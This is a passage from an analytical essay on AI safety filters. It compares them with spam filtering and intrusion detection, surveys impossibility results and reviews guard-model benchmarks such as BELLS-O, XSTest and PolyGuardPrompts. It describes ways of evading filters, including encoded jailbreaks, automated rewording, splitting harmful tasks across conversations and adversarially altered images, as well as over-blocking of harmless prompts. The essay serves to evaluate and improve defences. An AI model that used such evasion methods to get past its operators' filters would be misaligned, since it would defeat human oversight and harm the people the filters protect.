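An intruder could also overload a monitor. The monitor only watched copies of the traffic, so the network kept running without its protection. Microsoft's AI filter has the same weakness, because requests go through unfiltered when it is too slow. If a monitor reacted to attacks automatically, an intruder could fake attacks with forged sender addresses and make it cut off innocent computers, including ones the network depended on.

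### Why learning systems struggled with intrusions

Axelsson calculated that a detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events to be useful, then compared published test results with that target. Several systems, including all of the anomaly detectors, had rates between ten and 1,000 times too high, although the anomaly detection results came from a single study of two programs.

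The best signature system came close to the target in an evaluation sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. However, the evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the systems. False alarms didn't increase with the new attacks, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same.

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had published many of them. It argued that network monitoring is an unusually poor fit for the technology. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find new kinds of activity after training only on normal activity.

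Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual events happen all the time, and most are harmless. A detector can flag an unusual event without being able to determine whether it is an attack, so a person has to investigate. An online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm in intrusion detection wastes an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do far more harm. Researchers had little realistic public data for testing their systems. Sommer and Paxson still recommended machine learning for narrow, well-defined security tasks, and advised studying what a detector had learned.

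Most AI content filters avoid the hardest part of this problem because they learn from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless text, as spam filters do, and don't have to treat everything unfamiliar as suspicious. But they face the same shortage of real data. Anthropic had to use language models to write its examples of weapons requests, whereas Hotmail's users labelled half a million messages for Lowd and Meek.

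### What AI filters have in common with both

An AI filter also faces an adaptive opponent, but its operator can keep more of its workings secret. Axelsson noted that vendors of intrusion detection systems couldn't hide their signatures from intruders once the systems were on sale. An AI company runs its classifiers on its own servers, so an attacker usually has to work out how they behave from their decisions.

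Probing a chatbot can be easy, since a refusal often appears within seconds. Lowd and Meek concluded that if a spam filter made random errors on purpose, attackers could send more test messages and average the results. They thought the number of test messages needed, relative to the attacker's gain, mattered more. A spammer might reasonably send 100,000 test messages to find words that get 10 million others through, but even 10,000 would be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

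A shared filter is a more attractive target. Graham wanted every user to have a separately trained filter, so that a message written to beat one would still fail against others. A chatbot company typically uses the same classifier for very many people, so a jailbreak that one person discovers can work for all of them until the company updates the classifier.

Dangerous requests are about as rare as intrusions, but spam is common. A fifth of the mail in the one-week trial by Sahami and colleagues was junk, and by 2005 spam made up most email. About 92% of the messages flagged in that trial were junk. If only one message in 100,000 were harmful, a filter with the same error rates would be right about only one in 2,000 of the messages it flagged. The success of spam filters is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would perform on requests for weapons.

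The gap that Ptacek and Newsham found between the monitor and its target also exists in AI systems. A small classifier may not be able to interpret a language, code or indirect reference that the larger model behind it can. Anthropic's early output classifier, for example, couldn't read encoded replies. More capable chatbots can widen this gap if their filters don't improve at the same pace.

Intrusion detection suggests one way to narrow the gap between how a filter and the model it protects interpret text. Ptacek and Newsham noted that a monitor running on the protected computer can get information from the operating system about what is happening there. A linear probe has a similar advantage because it uses the model's own internal representation of the text. This access doesn't guarantee correct judgments, however, and early intrusion detection systems that used a computer's own logs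 also raised false alarms.

All three kinds of filter also get worse if nobody updates them. Spam filters needed retraining, and signature databases needed new entries. Harmless traffic changes too, so an old AI classifier can start blocking questions about a medicine or security tool that is newer than its training examples.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A filter that misses 0.5% of attempts could ruin a spammer's business, which depends on volume, but it may not stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer from an AI model. Graham estimated that at best 15 people in a million responded to spam. At that rate, ten million messages would bring 150 responses, and a filter that stopped 99.5% of the messages would leave less than one. If someone seeking a dangerous answer had an independent 0.5% chance on each attempt, 200 attempts would give that person a 63% chance of succeeding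 at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that blocks a request will probably block a close variation of it, while an adaptive attacker may improve with practice. The harm also varies. One fake sexual image can seriously hurt the person it shows, whereas one fraudulent email written by a chatbot does little until someone sends thousands like it. Sharma and colleagues argue that building a complicated weapon would take many correct answers. Intrusion is often a better comparison than spam for the most serious risks, because a single break-in can be enough.

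The two fields also differ in which errors they accept. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if the filter gave it a probability of more than 99.9% of being junk, because losing a legitimate message was much worse than seeing an unwanted one. By the threshold formula, this treats a wrongful block as 999 times as bad as a miss, the reverse of the cautious operator's ratio in the earlier example. Spam filters kept wrongful blocking low partly by letting doubtful mail through, which an operator with a large safety margin is unwilling to do. Users may also be able to find a blocked email in a junk folder, whereas a blocked answer may never be generated.

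In all three fields, disguising an attack can make it less effective. Graham predicted that filters would leave spammers with little more than a bland sentence and a link, which would attract fewer customers. A disguised network attack must still be valid for the target computer, which may tolerate less alteration than a human reader would. A disguised prompt must be clear enough for the model to give a correct and detailed answer, and some jailbreaks produce only vague answers. This limitation helps defenders less as models get better at interpreting unclear requests.

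Anyone can email a stranger, so email providers needed SPF, DomainKeys and years of records to judge a sender. AI companies start with more information about their users. Most people who use a powerful commercial chatbot have an account, and often a payment method on file, so the company can see repeated attempts to evade its filters, limit access or ban the user.

Accounts also have the weaknesses of sender reputation. A banned user can try to open a new account, which has no history. Automatic bans can also hurt innocent people, as automatic blocking did when intruders forged network addresses. Someone who gets into another person's account, or persuades that person to paste in a text full of forbidden material, can get the wrong user flagged. Account controls don't help with a model that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't see or control its use.

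The biggest difference is that an AI company controls both the filter and the system it protects. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, while email providers couldn't train their customers to ignore spam. It can also check the model's reply, whereas an email filter had to decide before the recipient did anything. Even when the request is strange, a useful answer usually has to contain the harmful information in a form a person can read, so an output or exchange classifier can look for it there.

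Checking replies works less well when someone uses an innocuous reply to do harm. A polite email asking an employee to confirm a password reset could come from a company's IT department or from a criminal. Checking also works less well when a person splits a task across several conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. Each reply may pass the check individually, and the operator can detect the pattern only by connecting the conversations, which is harder if they come from different accounts.

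## What theory says about the limits of filtering

Some of a filter's errors result from the threshold its operator chose, and others would remain no matter how well the filter was built. The records of spam filtering and intrusion detection include both kinds of error without distinguishing them. Theory can separate them, but only under assumptions that a real service may not meet.

### Why a sensible operator blocks mostly harmless content

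The cautious operator's cut-off of 0.1% came from weighing the penalty for a wrongful block against the penalty for a miss. If the penalty for a miss is 1,000 times as large, the cut-off is 1/1,001, so among exchanges at the cut-off the operator blocks 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. Elkan (2001) worked out when a set of such penalties is reasonable in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

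The same weighing of harms helps to choose between whole filters. The table below gives the total harm from errors at each of the three thresholds for the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges, measured in wrongful blocks.

| Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 51,000 | 150,000 |
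| Middle | 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| High | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 2,000,500 |

If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful blocks, the middle threshold does the least total harm, even though 98% of its alarms are false. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one prevents 15 misses and adds 4,500 wrongful blocks, or 300 for each miss prevented, which is worthwhile. Moving on to the low threshold would add 11,250 wrongful blocks per miss prevented, which is too many unless the operator considers a miss far more harmful. An operator who equates a miss with 100,000 wrongful blocks should choose the low threshold. Much of the dispute over safety margins is therefore about how much harm a miss does, which nobody can measure well for a rare catastrophe.

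### When a second layer helps

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request alone, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 1%. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

The second factor is 10% only if the filters' errors are independent. If the second filter misses everything the first one misses, the pair still misses 10%. If their errors are positively correlated, the pair misses between 1% and 10%. Filters with complementary weaknesses could miss less than 1%.

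Two filters' errors can be correlated because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plainly worded, and each filter misses 1% of those. The other 10% are disguised, and each filter misses 91% of them. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both filters miss the same 8.3% of harmful requests, nearly all of them disguised. An attacker who has learned to write only disguised requests gets 83% of them past both.

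In a small experiment reported in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues ran 1,097 published jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard 2, an older version of Meta's guard model, and then used the same filter to check the replies. About 34% of the prompts passed the first check, and 59% to 67% of the replies to those prompts passed the second, depending on which model had answered. So 20% to 23% of the attempts got past both checks, whereas two independent checks that each missed 34% would have let through 12%. The comparison is rough, because the second check excluded replies to the blocked prompts, and some of the replies that passed may have been harmless.

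Layers are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence, such as the text of a request and the history of the account. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier complement each other in this way, although the probe was trained on another classifier's scores and may repeat some of that classifier's errors.

Extra layers also add wrongful blocks. Two filters that each block 0.05% of harmless traffic can block up to 0.1% between them. A cascade avoids this because it blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it, but it misses anything that either stage misses. Two stages that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss 19% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same requests. Correlated misses therefore reduce the total missed by a cascade but increase the total missed by parallel layers.

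### Filtering as a game

The threshold rule treats each request as fixed, but an attacker can reword a request to lower its score without making it less harmful. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and an adversary. The adversary gains utility from each spam message that gets through and loses utility with every change to it. A rational adversary therefore disguises a message only when some successful disguise would lose it less utility than the message would gain.

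The spam filter weighted a wrongful block 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as a miss, whereas for dangerous AI requests a miss is worse. At the 1,000 weighting, it blocked only messages that were at least 99.8% likely to be spam.

The game begins with an ordinary Bayesian filter that takes no account of the adversary. The adversary, who knows exactly how it works, finds the cheapest disguise for each message it would block. The filter's designer then responds by working backwards. For each incoming message *x′*, the new filter asks which spam messages *x* the adversary would have turned into it, and adds up their probabilities:

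$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here *A*(*x*) is the version of *x* that the adversary sends. An innocent-looking message can now count as suspicious because a disguised advertisement would look like it.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with a wrongful block ten times as bad as a miss:

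| What the adversary could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter prevented nearly all the evasion by added words, but less of the evasion by synonyms. Neither filter wrongly blocked more than two legitimate messages.

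The figures overstate how well the defender would do in practice, because the new filter knew the adversary's costs and gains exactly, while the adversary assumed that the filter was still the old one. Dalvi and colleagues concede that real players are unlikely to know so much about each other.

They also ran the contest for many rounds, with the adversary adapting to each new filter. The adversary-aware filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but when the adversary could add words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers then switched to other words, and the first set came to look innocent again.

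To stop an attack in this model, a filter only has to make the easiest working disguise take more effort than the attack is worth to the attacker, so it doesn't need to catch every possible disguise.

### Rules that no program can apply perfectly

Some limits on filtering hold no matter how much effort either side puts in. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no filter can block all code that would act as malware and pass all other code.

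The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, or to models whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. They point to the long struggle with computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not. Any filter that catches everything such a rule forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

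A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted output less often than that rate. They also prove that no general method can construct all these filters. For a model with a length limit, a perfect filter exists in principle because there are only finitely many texts to classify, but it might be an impossibly long list.

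Their most practical result is that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions for an agent if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. This holds even when no filter could predict those actions from the program's text. OpenAI's agent monitor doesn't meet the condition, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance.

Glukhov and colleagues have another result that does hold for texts of limited length. They assume that a model can follow any instruction to rewrite its answer in a reversible way, and that the user may know how to reverse it. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the reply can't distinguish a harmless text from a disguised harmful one, so it must allow everything or nothing. The proof doesn't apply to exchange classifiers, because they can also read the instruction. They are still vulnerable to a user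 who collects individually harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them elsewhere.

### Filters weaker than the model

The best-known impossibility result is about computing power. Ball and colleagues first published it as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). It concerns an input filter that runs much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings. It also assumes that innocent requests are varied, as real users' requests are.

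The cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long series of steps to solve, and extra processors can't shorten the series. Cryptographers have proposed several candidates, though nobody has proved outright that any is secure. The assumption matters because the model has time to solve such a puzzle and the filter doesn't.

Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent requests, some language model responds to a set of harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones appreciably better than by guessing. Such a filter could block the harmful requests only by blocking innocent ones about as often. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that rewrite requests using certain kinds of edits, so rewriting doesn't solve the problem in general either.

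Ball and colleagues design the model used in their proof. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by co-author Greg Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem doesn't establish that any given deployed model is open to attack. The attacker needs no secret arrangement with the model, but the model must contain the hidden behaviour that the proof gives it. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body might impose a filter without knowing how a model works, so the filter would have to be safe for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a universal filter, but it is weaker for a company that needs a filter only for a model it trained itself.

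The theorem also leaves open what a filter as powerful as the model could do. Marinov and Fitzgerald find this little reassurance, because an operator who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model, and one who didn't would need a way to check it. The theorem doesn't cover linear probes either, because they read the model's activations, but this is not evidence that they work.

Ball and colleagues' result for output filters sounds stronger, since it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But their proof constructs a new measure of harm as well as a new model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this clear when it restates the proof. The result applies to answers whose harm emerges only later, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues say that output filters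 are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their result gives little reason to think that a filter can't recognise plainly written weapon instructions.

Ball and colleagues proved that no external filter that uses little compute is safe for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than this proof supports in concluding that there will always be a way through any filter.

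### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a successful attack exists does not show how much time and skill a person needs to find it, or whether the answer is any good. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, and that someone who assembles a forbidden answer from innocent pieces must already know how they fit together. Critics of cryptographic proofs can also object that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such contrived models by accident. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) phrases this objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is the standard training method. In response, the paper hypothesizes that safety training can take the adversary's role. It deals with probes for deceptive models, so it bears only indirectly on content filters.

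The objection that these attacks require skill is weaker than it looks, at least for small filters. When Ball and colleagues disguised their jailbreak prompts with simple encodings, which required no advanced cryptography, the share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers exploited the same gap in live chatbots.

But an attack succeeds only if the model also understands the disguised request and answers it well. Those percentages don't show how often that happened, and for a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ball and colleagues offer only two examples. A filter can also block a prompt because it is disguised, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to treat requests for encoded replies this way.

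Ball and colleagues defend contrived proofs by citing a precedent. Many people considered a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. This case shows that a theoretical weakness can be exploited in practice, but not how often that happens.

The objection refutes the claim that filters are futile, since a filter can be worth having if it makes attacks slow, expensive or unreliable. But it does not show that attacks will stay that way. The gap in computing power between filter and model lasts as long as the filter is much cheaper to run, and one skilled person can publish a method that unskilled people can then use. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that more filtering effort reduced harmful output but never eliminated it.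 This is weak evidence, because they judged harm largely by keywords.

Amer and colleagues give a simple expression for what is at stake. If a share α of all uses comes from adversaries, an adversary succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of harm, the expected loss per use is at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

In the hypothetical service at its middle threshold, α is one in 100,000, σ is 5% and λ is 1,000 wrongful blocks, so the loss over 10 million exchanges is equivalent to 5,000 wrongful blocks. If attackers learned to get half their requests through, the loss would rise to 50,000, even if the filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed the same. None of the theorems gives a value of σ for a real filter.

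## Benchmark tests of filters

The easiest way to estimate how often a filter fails is to run it on prompts whose correct answers are already known. Researchers publish sets of these prompts as benchmarks, and developers report the scores when they release a new filter.

### From labelled prompts to a score

Testers usually run every filter on the same labelled prompts at a fixed threshold, then count the harmful prompts each filter catches and the harmless ones it flags.

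In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers this way. Their main test has 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories. They wrote some of the harmful requests themselves, took others from existing collections and had a language model generate the rest. They left out borderline cases. The best filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

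A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 of them, so zero errors in 300 rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In the hypothetical service, a 1% rate would mean about 100,000 wrongful blocks, 20 times as many as at the middle threshold. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% with the same confidence would take about 6,000 harmless requests and no errors. Waibl and colleagues ran their test five times, but on the same 300 requests, so the repeats did not enlarge the sample.

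Many benchmarks report a single number called F1, which combines precision *P* with the detection rate *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Like precision, F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the prompts are harmful, and 0.77 if a tenth are.

The gap between precision in a test and in live traffic can be much larger. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller version of Astroware's guard model had a precision of 91.8% across seven benchmarks and flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. In the hypothetical service, it would catch 90 harmful exchanges and flag about 430,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be 0.02%. Ordinary traffic is probably easier than a benchmark, where many harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous, but benchmark results can't show how much easier.

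### Specialised filters and general models

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised filters with six general language models, which they asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised filter, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts but less than 1% of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than harmful content.

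The title refers to an older argument in AI research, that general methods using more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The ranking behind it also depends on how the team combined its results. A post with the same title, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, gives the weights. With *d* for the two detection rates and *f* for the false positive rate on plain prompts, the score is

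$$0.25\,d_{\text{plain}} + 0.25\,d_{\text{disguised}} + 0.5\,(1-f)$$

A filter that never flags anything scores 0.5. LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly every plain request, and GPT-4 scored 0.93. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.82, but it was a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions.

A year later, BELLS-O gave more mixed results. The table shows the leading specialised and general systems for plain requests, and selected systems for jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in text to make a model disobey its operator or user).

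| Task | System | Type | Attacks or harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

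On plain requests, specialised systems and general models were about equally accurate, but the specialised systems were typically five times as fast. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the prompt injections, though the testers had asked them to look for harm, not injection.

Part of the change from 2025 comes from newer filters. The test was also easier for specialised systems, because Waibl and colleagues ran each one only on the job it was built for. The 2025 team had also tested jailbreak detectors on plain requests, reasoning that a real filter has to handle every kind of threat.

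Lakera Guard's false positive rate varied widely with the choice of harmless prompts. In the 2025 test, where the harmless prompts were plainly worded, it flagged about 10% of them. In BELLS-O, it flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues count these flags as errors because the underlying request is innocent, but an operator who wants to stop people from experimenting with jailbreaks might consider many of those flags correct.

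### Wrong labels, leaked prompts and convenient thresholds

Benchmark labels can be wrong. Astroware's smaller model had an average F1 of 0.909 on the seven benchmarks, against 0.870 for the best competitor, a model almost nine times its size. Astroware then reviewed 1,420 of its own models' errors and attributed 51.5% to bad labels. One benchmark had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. By Astroware's count, labelling mistakes accounted for 77% of the apparent misses and 3% of the false alarms. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

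The examples are convincing, but the corrected figures favour Astroware. Astroware judged the labels by the same constitution that had shaped the model's training data. It also didn't review its competitors' errors, some of which probably came from the same bad labels. Answers from its own model that matched a wrong label still counted as correct.

A filter can also score too high because it was trained on the test prompts or similar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by testing ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young's totals imply that it caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones,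 so the drop isn't explained by the new set's much smaller share of harmless prompts, which a lenient filter easily classifies correctly.

The filters may have scored lower on the new prompts because they had already trained on the old ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or business. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, but a small drop doesn't prove that a filter is good, because it could do badly on both sets. Granite Guardian was also one of two guard models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

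*GuardNet* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a filter called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from another collection. Half of those 200 prompts were harmful, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.67. Memorised examples may not be the only cause, because the second set consists mostly of plain requests, and LLM Guard, from the same developer, caught almost none of the plain requests in BELLS.

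A test can favour a filter even when no prompt has leaked. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the others. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the small model was probably responding to that model's style. After a different model paraphrased the prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

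Thresholds also affect rankings. Qwen3Guard's 94.9% is for the stricter of its two settings. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) found that their small embedding classifier caught every prompt from two families of attack at its default threshold of 0.25, but needed a threshold of 0.03 for a third family. An operator can't know which attack is coming, and always using 0.03 would block more harmless prompts. A fairer comparison would set every filter to the same false positive rate on one set of harmless prompts, then measure detection on a different set of prompts.

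### A test where the keyword list won

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested five safety filters for image generators with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from pornography to copyrighted characters. The researchers added each filter to an early version of Stable Diffusion, generated two images per prompt and had a vision-language model judge the results. The table shows how often at least one forbidden image got through.

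| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Cartoon characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 58.8% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| Broader image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 3.0% |

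The two image classifiers complement each other, since one catches sexual pictures and the other catches more violent ones. More surprisingly, a keyword list beat every classifier, but the test favored it in several ways. Existing lists didn't cover all the benchmark's categories, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a new one that did. They had also used a language model to reword the prompts so that each stated its forbidden content clearly.

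The keyword list's biggest advantage was that the filter comparison included no harmless prompts. A filter that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 0%, and a list long enough to cover 14 categories probably blocks many harmless prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used automated attacks that replaced the listed words, many forbidden images got past the list. The text classifier handled those attacks better but was weaker against indirect descriptions.

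### Tests of over-blocking

XSTest and the later OR-Bench were early attempts to measure wrongful blocks with harmless prompts that sound harmful. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results for their own guard model, which they trained against an automated attacker. It allowed 97.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard, its closest competitor on detection, allowed 94.0%. On a harder set of harmless requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, the figures were 80.0% and 59.0%.

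Filters still over-block, but XSTest no longer shows it well. Developers also use these tests as training data. Astroware lists about 21,000 records from XSTest among its sources, and Qi and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from OR-Bench. If a filter has trained on a test, its score on that test is weak evidence of how it will treat new phrases.

Qi and colleagues also retrained their guard without harmless examples. It flagged more harmful prompts, but the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests it allowed fell from 80% to 25%.

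### Performance across languages

A filter can be accurate in English and much less so in other languages. Astroware tested its models on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Other European | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
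| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indian | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The published averages match the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one Indian language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The last two rows therefore probably describe Hindi and Thai alone. People writing in either language would have about two in three of these harmless prompts blocked. A model five times the size still flagged 60.7% and 52.6% of them. Astroware attributes the problem to a shortage of training data for these languages. An early version of its filter rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful.

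Even in English, the smaller model flagged five times as many harmless prompts here as on the seven English benchmarks. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translated WildGuard material, and Astroware lists 49,550 WildGuard records among its training sources, but it regards PolyGuardPrompts as independent of its training data.

### False alarms that an attacker causes

Ordinary over-blocking tests do not account for people who deliberately try to get harmless requests blocked. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on four guard models that read both images and text. They slightly altered everyday photographs that the guards had passed, then paired them with realistic requests. The guards flagged between 76% and 86% of the combinations as unsafe.

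An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for other people to use them. The victims would see only that the service had rejected an ordinary photograph, and a service that counts flags against accounts might penalize them.

The attack requires full access to the guard model, and pictures altered to fool one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. The risk is therefore much greater for services that use a guard model anyone can download than for companies that keep their classifiers private. Compressing or blurring the pictures before the check helped only a little.

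### Why a fixed test overstates protection

A fixed test uses each harmful prompt once, but an adaptive attacker can keep trying. Qi and colleagues measured the difference with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The filter Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the requests in their original wording. When an automated attacker could reword each request up to 60 times, it got 99.7% of them past the filter, in fewer than three attempts on average.

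The results for Qwen3Guard's largest version cover almost the whole possible range:

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O, plain requests | Detection rate | 94.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, nine benchmarks | Average detection rate | 84.7% |
| Young, new prompts | Accuracy | 33.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, automated attacker | Requests it stopped every time | 0.3% |

The filter can still be useful despite the last figure, because most people who type a harmful request don't have software that rewrites it for them. The figure also depends on another model's judgement of whether each reworded request kept its original meaning, and a request that gets past the filter may not get a useful answer. But the 98.2% figure is almost no guide to how well the filter would resist someone who adapts. Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where adaptive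 attackers defeated most of the published defences that the team tested, including many that had looked strong on fixed tests.

Qi and colleagues used the same attacker to train their own guard. In each round, the attacker searched for prompts that the current guard misclassified, and the guard then trained on them. The resulting guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on the nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for a guard trained on the same number of attacks, all generated in advance.

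The more telling test used families of attack that the guard had never trained on. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% early in training to 26% by the end, compared with a final rate of 49% for a guard trained against an attacker with a fixed set of strategies. Training against an attacker that changes its strategies evidently helps a filter block new kinds of attack.

### What benchmark scores can settle

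Benchmarks are useful for comparing filters on known material. On Qi and colleagues' nine benchmarks, Google's ShieldGemma caught 54.0% of harmful prompts. An operator would need a strong reason to choose it over a filter that caught 95.0% and passed at least as many harmless prompts. A difference of one or two points means much less, because wrong labels or a different threshold could reverse it. Benchmarks can also reveal specific gaps, such as the one in Hindi, and show whether an update has made a filter miss attacks it used to catch.

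Low scores are more informative than high ones. A filter that misses plain, published requests will also miss some disguised ones. Even with a perfect score, it may still miss reworded versions of the same requests, so no fixed test can measure the adversary's success rate σ. Measuring it requires attackers who are free to change their approach, which is why companies pay people to attack their filters. A benchmark also cannot show how many of a service's actual users a filter will wrongly block, because the benchmark's designers chose the harmless prompts.

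Outsiders can't run these comparisons on some of the most important filters. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because the company uses them only with its own models and doesn't offer them separately.

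## Trials with paid human attackers

Companies that pay people to attack their filters usually offer a bug bounty, which is money for outsiders who find a flaw. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. The best-documented trials of AI filters cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more recent trials cover hacking.

### How a trial turns attacks into numbers

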